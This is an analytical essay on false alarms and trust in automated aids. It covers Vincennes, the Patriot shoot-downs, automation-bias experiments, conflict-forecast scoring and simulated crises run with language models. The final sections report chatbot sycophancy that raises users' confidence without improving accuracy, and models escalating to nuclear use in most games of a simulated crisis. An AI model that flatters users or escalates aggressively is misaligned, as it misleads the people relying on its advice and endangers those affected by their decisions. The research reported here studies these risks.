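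Fogarty thought the F-14 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. To read a transponder, the operator had to set his equipment to a particular place, and he seems to have left it set on the airfield for about 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. Fogarty found no equipment fault that could explain the false reports of a descent. The ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. Fogarty concluded that, under stress, crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment".

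The crew of USS Vincennes had good reasons to expect an attack. The ship was already in a gunfight, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of possible attacks around the American holiday on 4 July. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy had criticised the Stark's officers for failing to defend it. The Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship sent several radio warnings, which the Airbus did not answer, and Rogers held fire until it was well inside the range at which he had first planned to shoot.

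Under the three-way test, this case combines a data-handling mix-up with an ordinary proxy error. The mix-up involved the F-14 code, which was probably a genuine signal but came from another aircraft. The proxy error was treating an unidentified aircraft as hostile because it came from a military airfield, approached the ship and ignored warnings. An airliner on a scheduled flight would do all of that too, especially if its pilots did not realise that the warnings were for them. Fogarty's account contains no sign that anyone had tuned or rewarded a system in a way that made the error more likely.

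Vincennes is a poor example of people trusting a computer too much, although writers often use it as one. The computer showed the correct altitude, but Rogers acted on his crew's mistaken reports of what it showed. Better use of the computer's output might have saved the airliner. The design still deserves some blame, because operators had to work out for themselves whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which was one of the most useful facts for judging its intent.

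### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The US Army uses Patriot, a ground-based system, to shoot down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Armed forces call such attacks on their own side fratricide.

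Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew. The Tornado was descending towards its airfield, and its path fitted the system's rule for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. According to the British defence ministry's inquiry, the rule was more likely to match a friendly aircraft because it covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

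An identification check should have corrected the mistake, but the Tornado did not reply when the battery interrogated it. The battery did not have the codes for the encrypted identification mode, and investigators thought the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy when the equipment at either end may not be working, but the crew did not know that. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. With a direct link, they might have learned that the aircraft was friendly.

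The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had focused more on general threats than on recognising false alarms. They believed that a missile was heading for their radar, and fired in self-defence. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. Waiting would have been very dangerous, however, if the attack had been real.

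The F/A-18 was shot down after a different classification, in which the Patriot display showed an incoming ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army officer, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the missile track was false, and that commanders ordered the launchers to be ready but did not intend them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched once the launchers were ready. In this case people had a chance to intervene, but they misunderstood what their order would do.

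In a 2005 summary of its findings on Patriot, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that the identification equipment had performed badly and that the military's air defence systems did not share enough information for crews to know what was flying near them. It also criticised the largely automatic way Patriot was operated, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the Army was fighting. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries. The Board reasoned that these flights gave the batteries millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

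These numbers illustrate the base-rate problem. There were more than 4,500 friendly sorties for each Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged, and Iraq's air force did not fly at all. Mistakes were extremely rare relative to the number of aircraft the batteries detected, but Patriot engaged only nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of its engagements was an error.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who spent years studying Patriot crews, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated more and more of the system without working out what the operators should do. Their training consisted mostly of drills, which do not prepare people to notice when a machine is wrong. He also reported that tests before the war had revealed the misclassification problem, but that the Army neither solved it nor made sure crews knew about it.

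The Tornado's classification was an ordinary proxy error. Distribution shift made it much more likely, because the software was designed for many missiles but encountered many friendly aircraft. The missing replies were an additional fault in the system. Of the five cases, this one gives the best grounds for suspecting Goodhart's law. If engineers adjusted the rule until Patriot performed well in trials with many missiles and few friendly aircraft, they selected on a proxy that later failed. But Hawley's account suggests that trials had exposed the weakness, so the problem may instead have been a failure to fix a known flaw. The published findings do not establish which explanation is correct.

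### Why some officers fired and others waited

The missile-warning officers and the air defence crews differed in several ways at once.

| Case | Time available | Independent evidence | Expectation of attack | Cost of waiting if the threat was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Minutes | Satellites and radars, which showed nothing | Low | Limited, because bomber crews could prepare to take off meanwhile |
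| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Minutes | Ground radars, but only later | Raised by political tension | Less warning for Soviet leaders |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Less than ten minutes in the worst case | Satellites that watched land-based missiles but not submarines | Low | Possibly the loss of Moscow |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Correct data on the ship's own system | High, during a gunfight | Possibly a hit on the ship |
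| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | No identification reply and poor communications | High, during an invasion | Possibly the loss of the radar and its crew |

Strategic Air Command responded in less than two minutes in June 1980, faster than Rogers did, so time pressure alone does not explain why the outcomes differed. Its first response was to start engines, which crews could easily reverse. Rogers could send radio warnings, but after that he had to choose between firing and accepting the risk. Without a reversible step like starting engines, a crew has to act as if a doubtful reading is either true or false.

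Independent evidence helped in 1979, 1980 and 1995, and the Patriot crew had almost none, but this does not explain every outcome. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false even though he had no sensor that contradicted the satellites, only one that could not yet confirm their warning. Contradictory evidence also helps only if the person deciding sees and believes it. The Vincennes had accurate data on board, but its crew still misidentified the Airbus. The commander of USS Sides, an American frigate nearby that also tracked the aircraft, judged that it was not a threat.

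People's expectations probably affected how they read the evidence. The officers who dismissed the NORAD alarms and those who tracked the Norwegian rocket were not expecting a war, whereas Rogers and the Patriot crew were already in combat. Petrov is again the exception, because he doubted his alarm during a very tense autumn, a few weeks before Able Archer 83. His case shows that a tense officer can doubt a machine, but we can't tell from one case how many would.

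Two more differences could matter as much as those in the table. First, a false nuclear attack can look implausible, as when only five missiles appear or 220 have reportedly landed but nobody has noticed an impact, whereas a single hostile aircraft in a war zone is plausible. Second, Petrov and the NORAD duty officers could not launch anything and could pass the problem to someone else, while Rogers and the Patriot crew could fire on their own authority.

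The crews who fired had less time, higher expectations of attack, a more believable target and the power to act at once. All these differences favored firing, so five cases are too few to separate their effects. Giving the crews more independent sensors might have prevented both shoot-downs, or it might have given them more readings to misinterpret. An inquiry can explain convincingly how an error happened without establishing which change would have prevented it.

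### The alarms nobody recorded

The known cases are also a biased sample. An inquiry nearly always follows a shoot-down, but there is no public record when an operator looks at a suspicious track and decides that it is an airliner. Aegis and Patriot crews must have done this many times, but without a count, nobody can say how often they believe a mistaken reading.

Missile-warning records have similar gaps. The public did not learn of NORAD's alarm of 28 May 1980 until decades later, when the National Security Archive published Brown's memorandum. Official accounts also list different alarms. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for 6 June 1980, but Brown's memorandum and Hart and Goldwater's list do not. Equipment on a research satellite is known to have triggered warnings at Soviet radar stations in 1981, as did noise from the sun in 1982. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that some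 Russians still denied that any false alarms had occurred.

It is even harder to learn what other officers would have done. Petrov thought his decision owed a lot to his own judgement, and another officer on duty that night might have reported an attack. But that officer might also have done what Petrov did, or the General Staff might have dismissed the report. The closest comparison is between the commanders of the Vincennes and the Sides, who judged the same aircraft at the same time and disagreed. But the airliner did not seem to be heading for the Sides, and the Sides was not in a gunfight. To separate the effect of the officer from that of the situation, researchers would have to show many people the same false alarm and vary what else they could see.

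## What controlled experiments show about trust in automated aids

Psychologists have run experiments on trust in automated aids since the 1990s. They give many people the same task and an imperfect aid, and vary one thing at a time, such as how often the aid is wrong. Most participants have been students, so the results are better evidence of how people in general treat an aid than of what a crew would do in a war.

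People can trust an automated aid too much, which is called automation bias, or reject its output even when it is better than their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the aid raises no alarm and the person misses something, such as an attack, because they don't check. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong alarm or recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, and could respond to an attack that isn't happening.

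### An imperfect monitor in a simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who had a computerised monitor with students who did not. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students each made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed marked points on a map, and watched a set of gauges for dangerous readings. Half of them also had the monitor, which announced events and recommended a response.

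The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 scored events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the monitor was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. Even so, students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

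The students underrated the monitor but still checked it too little. On average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Workload may partly explain why they checked so little, because the joystick task never stopped and any look at the gauges took attention away from it. Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students might have described the monitor that way afterwards because they had made many errors. Later research suggests that people can make errors of commission by failing to look at all the relevant instruments, discounting what they see there, or looking without taking it in.

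Over all 100 events, students with the monitor did better than students without it. The students without it did better only on the events that the monitor got wrong. The published summary nevertheless states that they outperformed those with the monitor, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said this result should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

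| Events | Average correct with the monitor | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the monitor got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that the monitor got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The monitor gained the students about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6. If they had behaved the same way whatever its reliability, it would have become worse than having no monitor once it was wrong about one event in five. In practice, people adjust when an aid fails more often. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments and put the break-even point at about 70% reliability. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable helped people detect a signal, but one that was 60% reliable did not, which fits this estimate.

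The 70% figure does not apply to a missile warning system, because a single reliability figure does not separate how often the sensor is right when it gives an alarm from how often it is right when it gives none. The illustrative sensor described earlier is right more than 99.8% of the time, yet only about 1% of its peacetime alarms are real.

Bartlett and McCarley also found that people made too little use of the better aids. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports "strong automation disuse" even with a fairly sensitive aid, and people combined information with the aid less efficiently than pairs of people did with each other. Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict Skitka's result. In the detection tasks, people judged one signal at a time and could form their own opinion with little extra effort, whereas Skitka's students had to neglect one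 job to check another. People may rely on an aid mainly when it saves them work, and discount it once they have their own answer.

### Retargeting missiles under time pressure

Cummings and Guerlain tested a military decision aid in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, while the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. An operator might have to choose which of many missiles to send to a new target. Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half, passed a quiz, and then made two such choices from a printed table. For one choice, the table also had icons that ranked the three best missiles. For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because of an intelligence report that the ranking algorithm could not take into account.

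The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but their answers were no more accurate overall. They gave significantly more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong (p = 0.024). They decided no more slowly in those cases, so there is no sign that the conflict between the ranking and the intelligence made them stop to check.

This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of automation bias. The students given a wrong ranking also had an extra report to weigh, which made their problem harder, so some might have got it wrong even without a ranking. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish the cause. They still left the ranking out of their next prototype, which would just list the missiles that could reach the target.

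*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, a later study by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, tested whether people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when they are short of time. The planners used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. This is evidence that people use an aid more often under time pressure, but not that they believe it more readily.

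### A second person, a warning and a sense of responsibility

Having a second person watch the same instruments did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment with 144 students. Of these, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. The co-pilots shared responsibility for spotting events but also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A second person who relies on the same monitor may make the same errors as the first.

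The same experiment varied the training. Some students learned only that they could check the monitor's instructions, some that they must check them, and some also learned about errors of omission and commission. On average, these groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, respectively. Only the training about errors clearly reduced this number, and it did not reduce errors of omission. Adding the word "verify" to each instruction had no effect. Students may find it easier to remember to doubt an instruction than to remember to look for problems when there is no instruction.

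Professional pilots also rely too much on automated aids. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-type pilots in simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that a service could produce the same result by assigning responsibility. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there, which is a reason to be cautious about what any crew recalls after an incident.

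### How false alarms affect trust

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, a person's readiness to act when the alarm sounds, from reliance, their readiness to carry on as normal when it is silent. An ideal user's compliance would depend only on the share of alarms that are real, and their reliance only on the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

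In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared four groups who flew a simulated drone. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable. One of these imperfect aids had a low threshold and tended to give false alarms, while the other had a high threshold and tended to miss faults. The experimenters recorded where people looked, and the results broadly fitted the distinction between compliance and reliance.

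Compliance and reliance are not completely separate, though. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both. A likely reason is that a false alarm is hard to overlook and makes the whole system seem poor, whereas people may never notice a miss. After many false alarms, people learn to respond late or not at all, which is harmful when an alarm is true.

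Even so, designers should not always raise the threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* concludes that systems prone to misses also impair performance, and that an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. This result probably depends on the number of false alarms. People can tolerate four for every miss, but a missile warning centre may have hundreds of false alarms and no real attack, so its staff never see a correct alarm.

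### A survey experiment in nine countries

Most of these studies used small groups of students from one country, but Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). The countries were Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only people in cities.

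The participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features obscured. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether it came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They also described the adviser as extensively trained and tested or as still in training and testing.

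The main finding is that people with middling scores on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience were the most likely to change their answer after advice from an algorithm. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They interpret the pattern to mean that complete novices are slightly averse to algorithms, people with a little knowledge trust them too much, and experts are better calibrated.

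The curve fits that account but does not show bias directly. It includes every change of answer, and much of the advice was correct, so the people in the middle may have been accepting good advice as well as bad. The right-hand end is also based on relatively few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86. The results for people who had done badly during practice are better evidence. When they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the change was right about half the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% of the time for those with a lot.

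Describing an algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by only about two percentage points, and made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. Performance in the practice rounds had a larger effect. People who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after an algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. The public may not be a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn argue that it is, because nothing suggests that the two groups would do the task differently, but their next experiment gives reason to doubt this.

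### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets by email in May 2025, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

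| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the same easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
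| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also considered how well tested the adviser was, which made almost no difference to this part of the public. They responded similarly to human and algorithmic advisers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the reverse was true of the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

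They acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were much better at the task, so they had less need of advice. In a statistical model that allowed for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's. But background in AI had no significant effect in that model, which does not fit well with the idea that knowing about AI protects people. The groups also differed in ways the model did not cover. The cadets were at one American academy in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

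The finding on algorithm aversion needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that it was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. But only about half of the rounds can have had correct advice, so the reported rate of 45% implies that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations, which distrust alone is unlikely to explain. The totals suggest that the count includes every easier round with AI advice, even when the advice agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who kept a correct first answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

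If first answers were right as often as they were during practice, correct AI advice would have contradicted about 380 of the public's first answers and about 60 of the cadets'. The public accepted about 80 of these corrections, or a fifth, and the cadets accepted about 30, or half. On this rough estimate, the cadets were less averse to algorithms as well as less biased towards them. First answers were probably less accurate under time pressure than during practice, so the true gap between the groups could be smaller.

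Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, but Fogarty's inquiry suggests that the crew misread or misreported the display. Ignoring an aid and misunderstanding it can lead to the same mistake, and researchers can't tell which happened if they record only the final answer.

### Language models and growing confidence

A recommendation about an aircraft is a single label, but a language model can also give reasons, and users can keep asking it questions until they get an answer they like. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes two studies from early 2026. In the first, researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive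 surrender".

The second study, from Princeton, concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its user. The researchers found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour had much the same effect as giving people only evidence that confirmed their views, increasing their confidence but bringing them "no closer to the truth". Defense One gives no sample sizes or error rates for either study, so its account shows the direction of the effects but not their size.

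If the Princeton result holds for intelligence work, a chatbot could reinforce a single analyst's suspicion of an attack, as the KGB's London office reinforced Moscow's. The analyst would ask about signs of an attack, receive some, and become surer without learning anything that would distinguish an attack from an exercise. This would be a Goodhart-style failure if developers had trained or chosen the model for answers that users liked, because they would have used approval as a proxy for accuracy.

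Defense One also reports on an Air Force Research Laboratory paper arguing that language models make their users' reasoning more alike. Several analysts who consult the same model may then agree for the same wrong reason, and a commander could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Why one aid can cause both errors

People need a proxy for whether an aid is right today, and they usually use its record. A good record makes them check less. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, therefore studied the first failure after a run of correct advice, when people have had no reason to expect one. Trust can drop sharply once people notice a failure. Other experiments have found that failures affect trust more than an equal amount of correct advice does. The same person may therefore accept an aid's first false alarm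 too easily and later reject a true one.

A crisis could lead a crew to trust an automated aid too much and then too little, all within days. Suppose an aircraft classifier has worked well in peacetime, when nearly everything it tracked was an airliner on a normal route. In a crisis it starts to track military aircraft flying in unusual ways, and it wrongly labels one of them hostile with 99% confidence. The crew believe it because they have seen it perform well for months and have no experience of how it behaves under these conditions. After 20 more false alarms, they stop believing it even when it is right.

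This distrust can be unwarranted even if every alarm so far has been false. In the earlier threshold example, a service that moves to a more sensitive setting in a crisis gets about 30 times as many false alarms. But attacks have also become 100 times more likely, so the chance that any one alarm is real rises from about 1% to about 4%. The crew can't observe that rise. They see only the extra false alarms and conclude that the system has got worse, even though each alarm now deserves more attention.

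To solve this, the crew would need to know which conditions make the aid unreliable and whether those conditions apply now. A warning that the aid is imperfect would not be enough, since Skitka's students already knew that about theirs. The cadets responded to how well tested an adviser was, which suggests that some people can use more specific information. But the cadets were given a single, clear description of their adviser, whereas a crew in a crisis may have to work out for themselves that their aid's test results no longer apply.

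### How far the results apply to a crisis

The participants in these experiments risked almost nothing. Students who followed a wrong instruction lost a point, and cadets identified aircraft with no lives at stake. It is unclear whether the results therefore overestimate or underestimate automation bias. People might check an aid more carefully if lives depended on it, but fear and exhaustion might also make them check less. None of the experiments created that kind of fear, even those with time limits of 7 or 10 seconds.

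Few of the participants did military work. The cadets were still in training, the pilots in Mosier's study flew simulated flights rather than watching for an attack, and nearly everyone else was a student or a member of the public. Experience might help, but it does not reliably keep people from relying too heavily on an aid. Wrong computer advice makes radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, and one later study found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

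The aircraft experiments also measured only errors of commission. Participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer, so Kahn and colleagues could not test whether cadets miss a threat because an aid is silent. Skitka's experiments did test whether people miss events when an aid is silent, but her monitor went wrong 12 times in little more than an hour. An officer at a warning centre may go years without seeing the system miss anything, so the habit of checking has far longer to fade. Experimenters would find that hard to reproduce, because each participant can be surprised by a first failure only once and would have to use a working aid for months beforehand.

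## What tests on past data and simulated crises show

The experiments on automation bias measured how people treat an aid, but researchers also test the software itself. Some run conflict-forecasting models on records of past wars, which is relevant to strategic warning. Others have language models lead imaginary countries through a crisis, which is relevant to the advice a model might give after a warning arrives.

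### Training and scoring a forecast

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a research project based in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts how many people will die each month in armed conflicts that involve a government. It makes these forecasts for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of land about 55 km across.

In 2023 VIEWS invited other teams to compete with their own models, under rules set out in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024). Each team trained its model on about 100 variables for every place and month from 1990 to 2017. The teams then forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data that had existed by the previous October. The organisers scored the forecasts against the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's death counts.

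The score measures how closely forecasts match death counts, which is only a proxy for the useful warning governments want. VIEWS can hardly measure usefulness itself. Its users include the British, German and Canadian governments, but it rarely learns what they do with the forecasts because the subject is politically sensitive (VIEWS, 2026).

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that prove right, but it is a very poor proxy when violence is rare. Hegre and colleagues report that 87% of country-months and 99% of square-months have no deaths. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 squares have violence this month. In 95 of them the fighting has continued from last month, and in 5 it is new. Another 5 squares had fighting last month but are now quiet.

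| Illustrative model | Correct forecasts | Accuracy | New outbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts peace | 9,900 | 99% | 0 of 5 |
| Forecasts the same as last month | 9,990 | 99.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Same as last month, plus 23 warnings of new violence, 3 of them right | 9,973 | 99.73% | 3 of 5 |

The first model is 99% accurate but useless. The second is more accurate still, but it just repeats what happened last month. Only the third gives any warning of new violence, and it is less accurate than the second because its 20 false alarms outnumber its 3 correct warnings. A developer who chose a model by accuracy would pick the second and miss every outbreak. By the test used for the earlier cases, that would be a Goodhart-style failure, because the choice of score would have caused it.

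### A better score, and its limits

The organisers knew about this problem. They asked for a range of possible death counts with probabilities, because a single best guess is nearly always zero in a place that is still at peace. They ranked entries mainly by the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, on which lower is better:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and y is the number of deaths that occurred. The term 1[x ≥ y] is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. The score adds up the squared gap between F(x) and that term over every possible death count. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS is the size of the error.

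CRPS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best average result by giving the probabilities they believe, but the advantage can be tiny. Suppose a place has a 1% chance each month of an outbreak that kills 120 people, and no deaths otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast with exactly those probabilities scores 0.012 in a quiet month and about 117.6 in a month with an outbreak. A forecast of no deaths scores 0 and 120. The first forecast averages 1.188 and the second 1.2, a difference of 1%, yet the first does worse in 99 months out of 100. An official who compared them over a few quiet years would probably choose the forecast of no deaths.

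CRPS also gives no credit for a near miss in another month or square, as Hegre and colleagues acknowledge, though they want forecasts to get credit for being close in time and space. Suppose a model forecasts 100 deaths in March and none in April, and the fighting starts in April and kills 100. The model is wrong by 100 in both months, while a model that forecast peace throughout is wrong by 100 only in April. The forecast of peace therefore scores better, even though most governments would much rather have had the warning.

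Large wars also count for far more than small ones, because the organisers score forecasts on the raw number of deaths. A 10% error on a war that kills 10,000 people a month adds 1,000 to the total error, whereas missing a new conflict that kills 100 adds only 100. A team trying to move up the ranking therefore has more to gain from improving its forecasts for known wars than from predicting new ones.

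### What the competitions found

Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts to the challenge. They had to forecast both the test years and July 2024 to June 2025, which was then still in the future. The organisers locked the forecasts for this later period until the outcomes were known, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), a paper by one of the teams. This is a much stricter test than forecasting past events, because nobody can tune a model to events that have not occurred.

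Hegre and colleagues published their article in July 2024, when the forecast year had only just begun, so it scores only some simple baselines on past years and leaves the entrants for a later article. The baselines are still informative. These are their average CRPS values for countries:

| Baseline | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
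| The last known month repeats itself | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Any of the country's own last 12 months | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 22.5 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

In 2019 most wars continued much as before, and a country's own recent history was by far the best guide to future deaths. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, forecasts based on that history did slightly worse than a forecast of no deaths anywhere. The best baseline that year gave every country the same odds.

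In 2023, the "last month" baseline failed the other way, by forecasting too many deaths. A forecast of no deaths would have had an average error equal to the average number of deaths, about 54 per country-month. The baseline's average error was 679, so it must have forecast at least 625 deaths per country-month on average. It was repeating the count from October 2022, which was extremely high, probably because of the war in Ethiopia. A truce followed there in November, which suggests that a "no change" forecast also misses the end of a war.

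For the small squares, the forecast of no deaths anywhere scored 0.45. The strongest competing forecast also scored 0.45 but did better on the two secondary measures. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) explains that this forecast used 108 past values, taken from the last 12 months in the square and its neighbours.

The best evidence on how real entrants compare with a baseline comes from an earlier VIEWS competition. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) reports that 15 teams forecast the change in deaths in Africa for October 2020 to March 2021, as well as for some past years. On common measures, a model that always forecast no change beat most of the entries. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in peaceful places. However, *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) found that combining the entries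 gave better forecasts than the average single model.

One entry in the later challenge shows how optimising a model for a score can make it less useful for warning. Its designers used each country's past death counts and chose how many months to include by minimising CRPS. They describe the result as simple and transparent, and acknowledge that it cannot predict an outbreak. This would become a Goodhart-style failure if a government picked the model for its good score and then relied on it to warn of new wars, but nobody was misled here. Other teams looked for signals that might change before anyone dies, and one team used topics from more than six million newspaper articles.

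Forecasts that stay close to past data can also cause false alarms. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. A rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted 8 such squares. However, the paper presents ShapeFinder as the improvement, which gave its authors a reason to choose an example in which it did well.

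### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can't easily score a language model's advice in a real war, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a leader had followed it. They have therefore tested models in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. They reported that the models "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' responses.

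Payne (2026) ran longer games in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne numbered the options for his own analysis but showed the models only the descriptions. He also added accidents, so that a nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something one to three steps worse, and only the side responsible knew that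 it was unintended.

### Nuclear signalling or nuclear strikes

Press coverage is confusing about what happened in 95% of the games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opens by reporting that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. It then gives the same figure for "nuclear signalling", meaning alerts and threats.

Payne writes in one passage of the paper that both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and in another that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. Each figure means 20 of the 21 games. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

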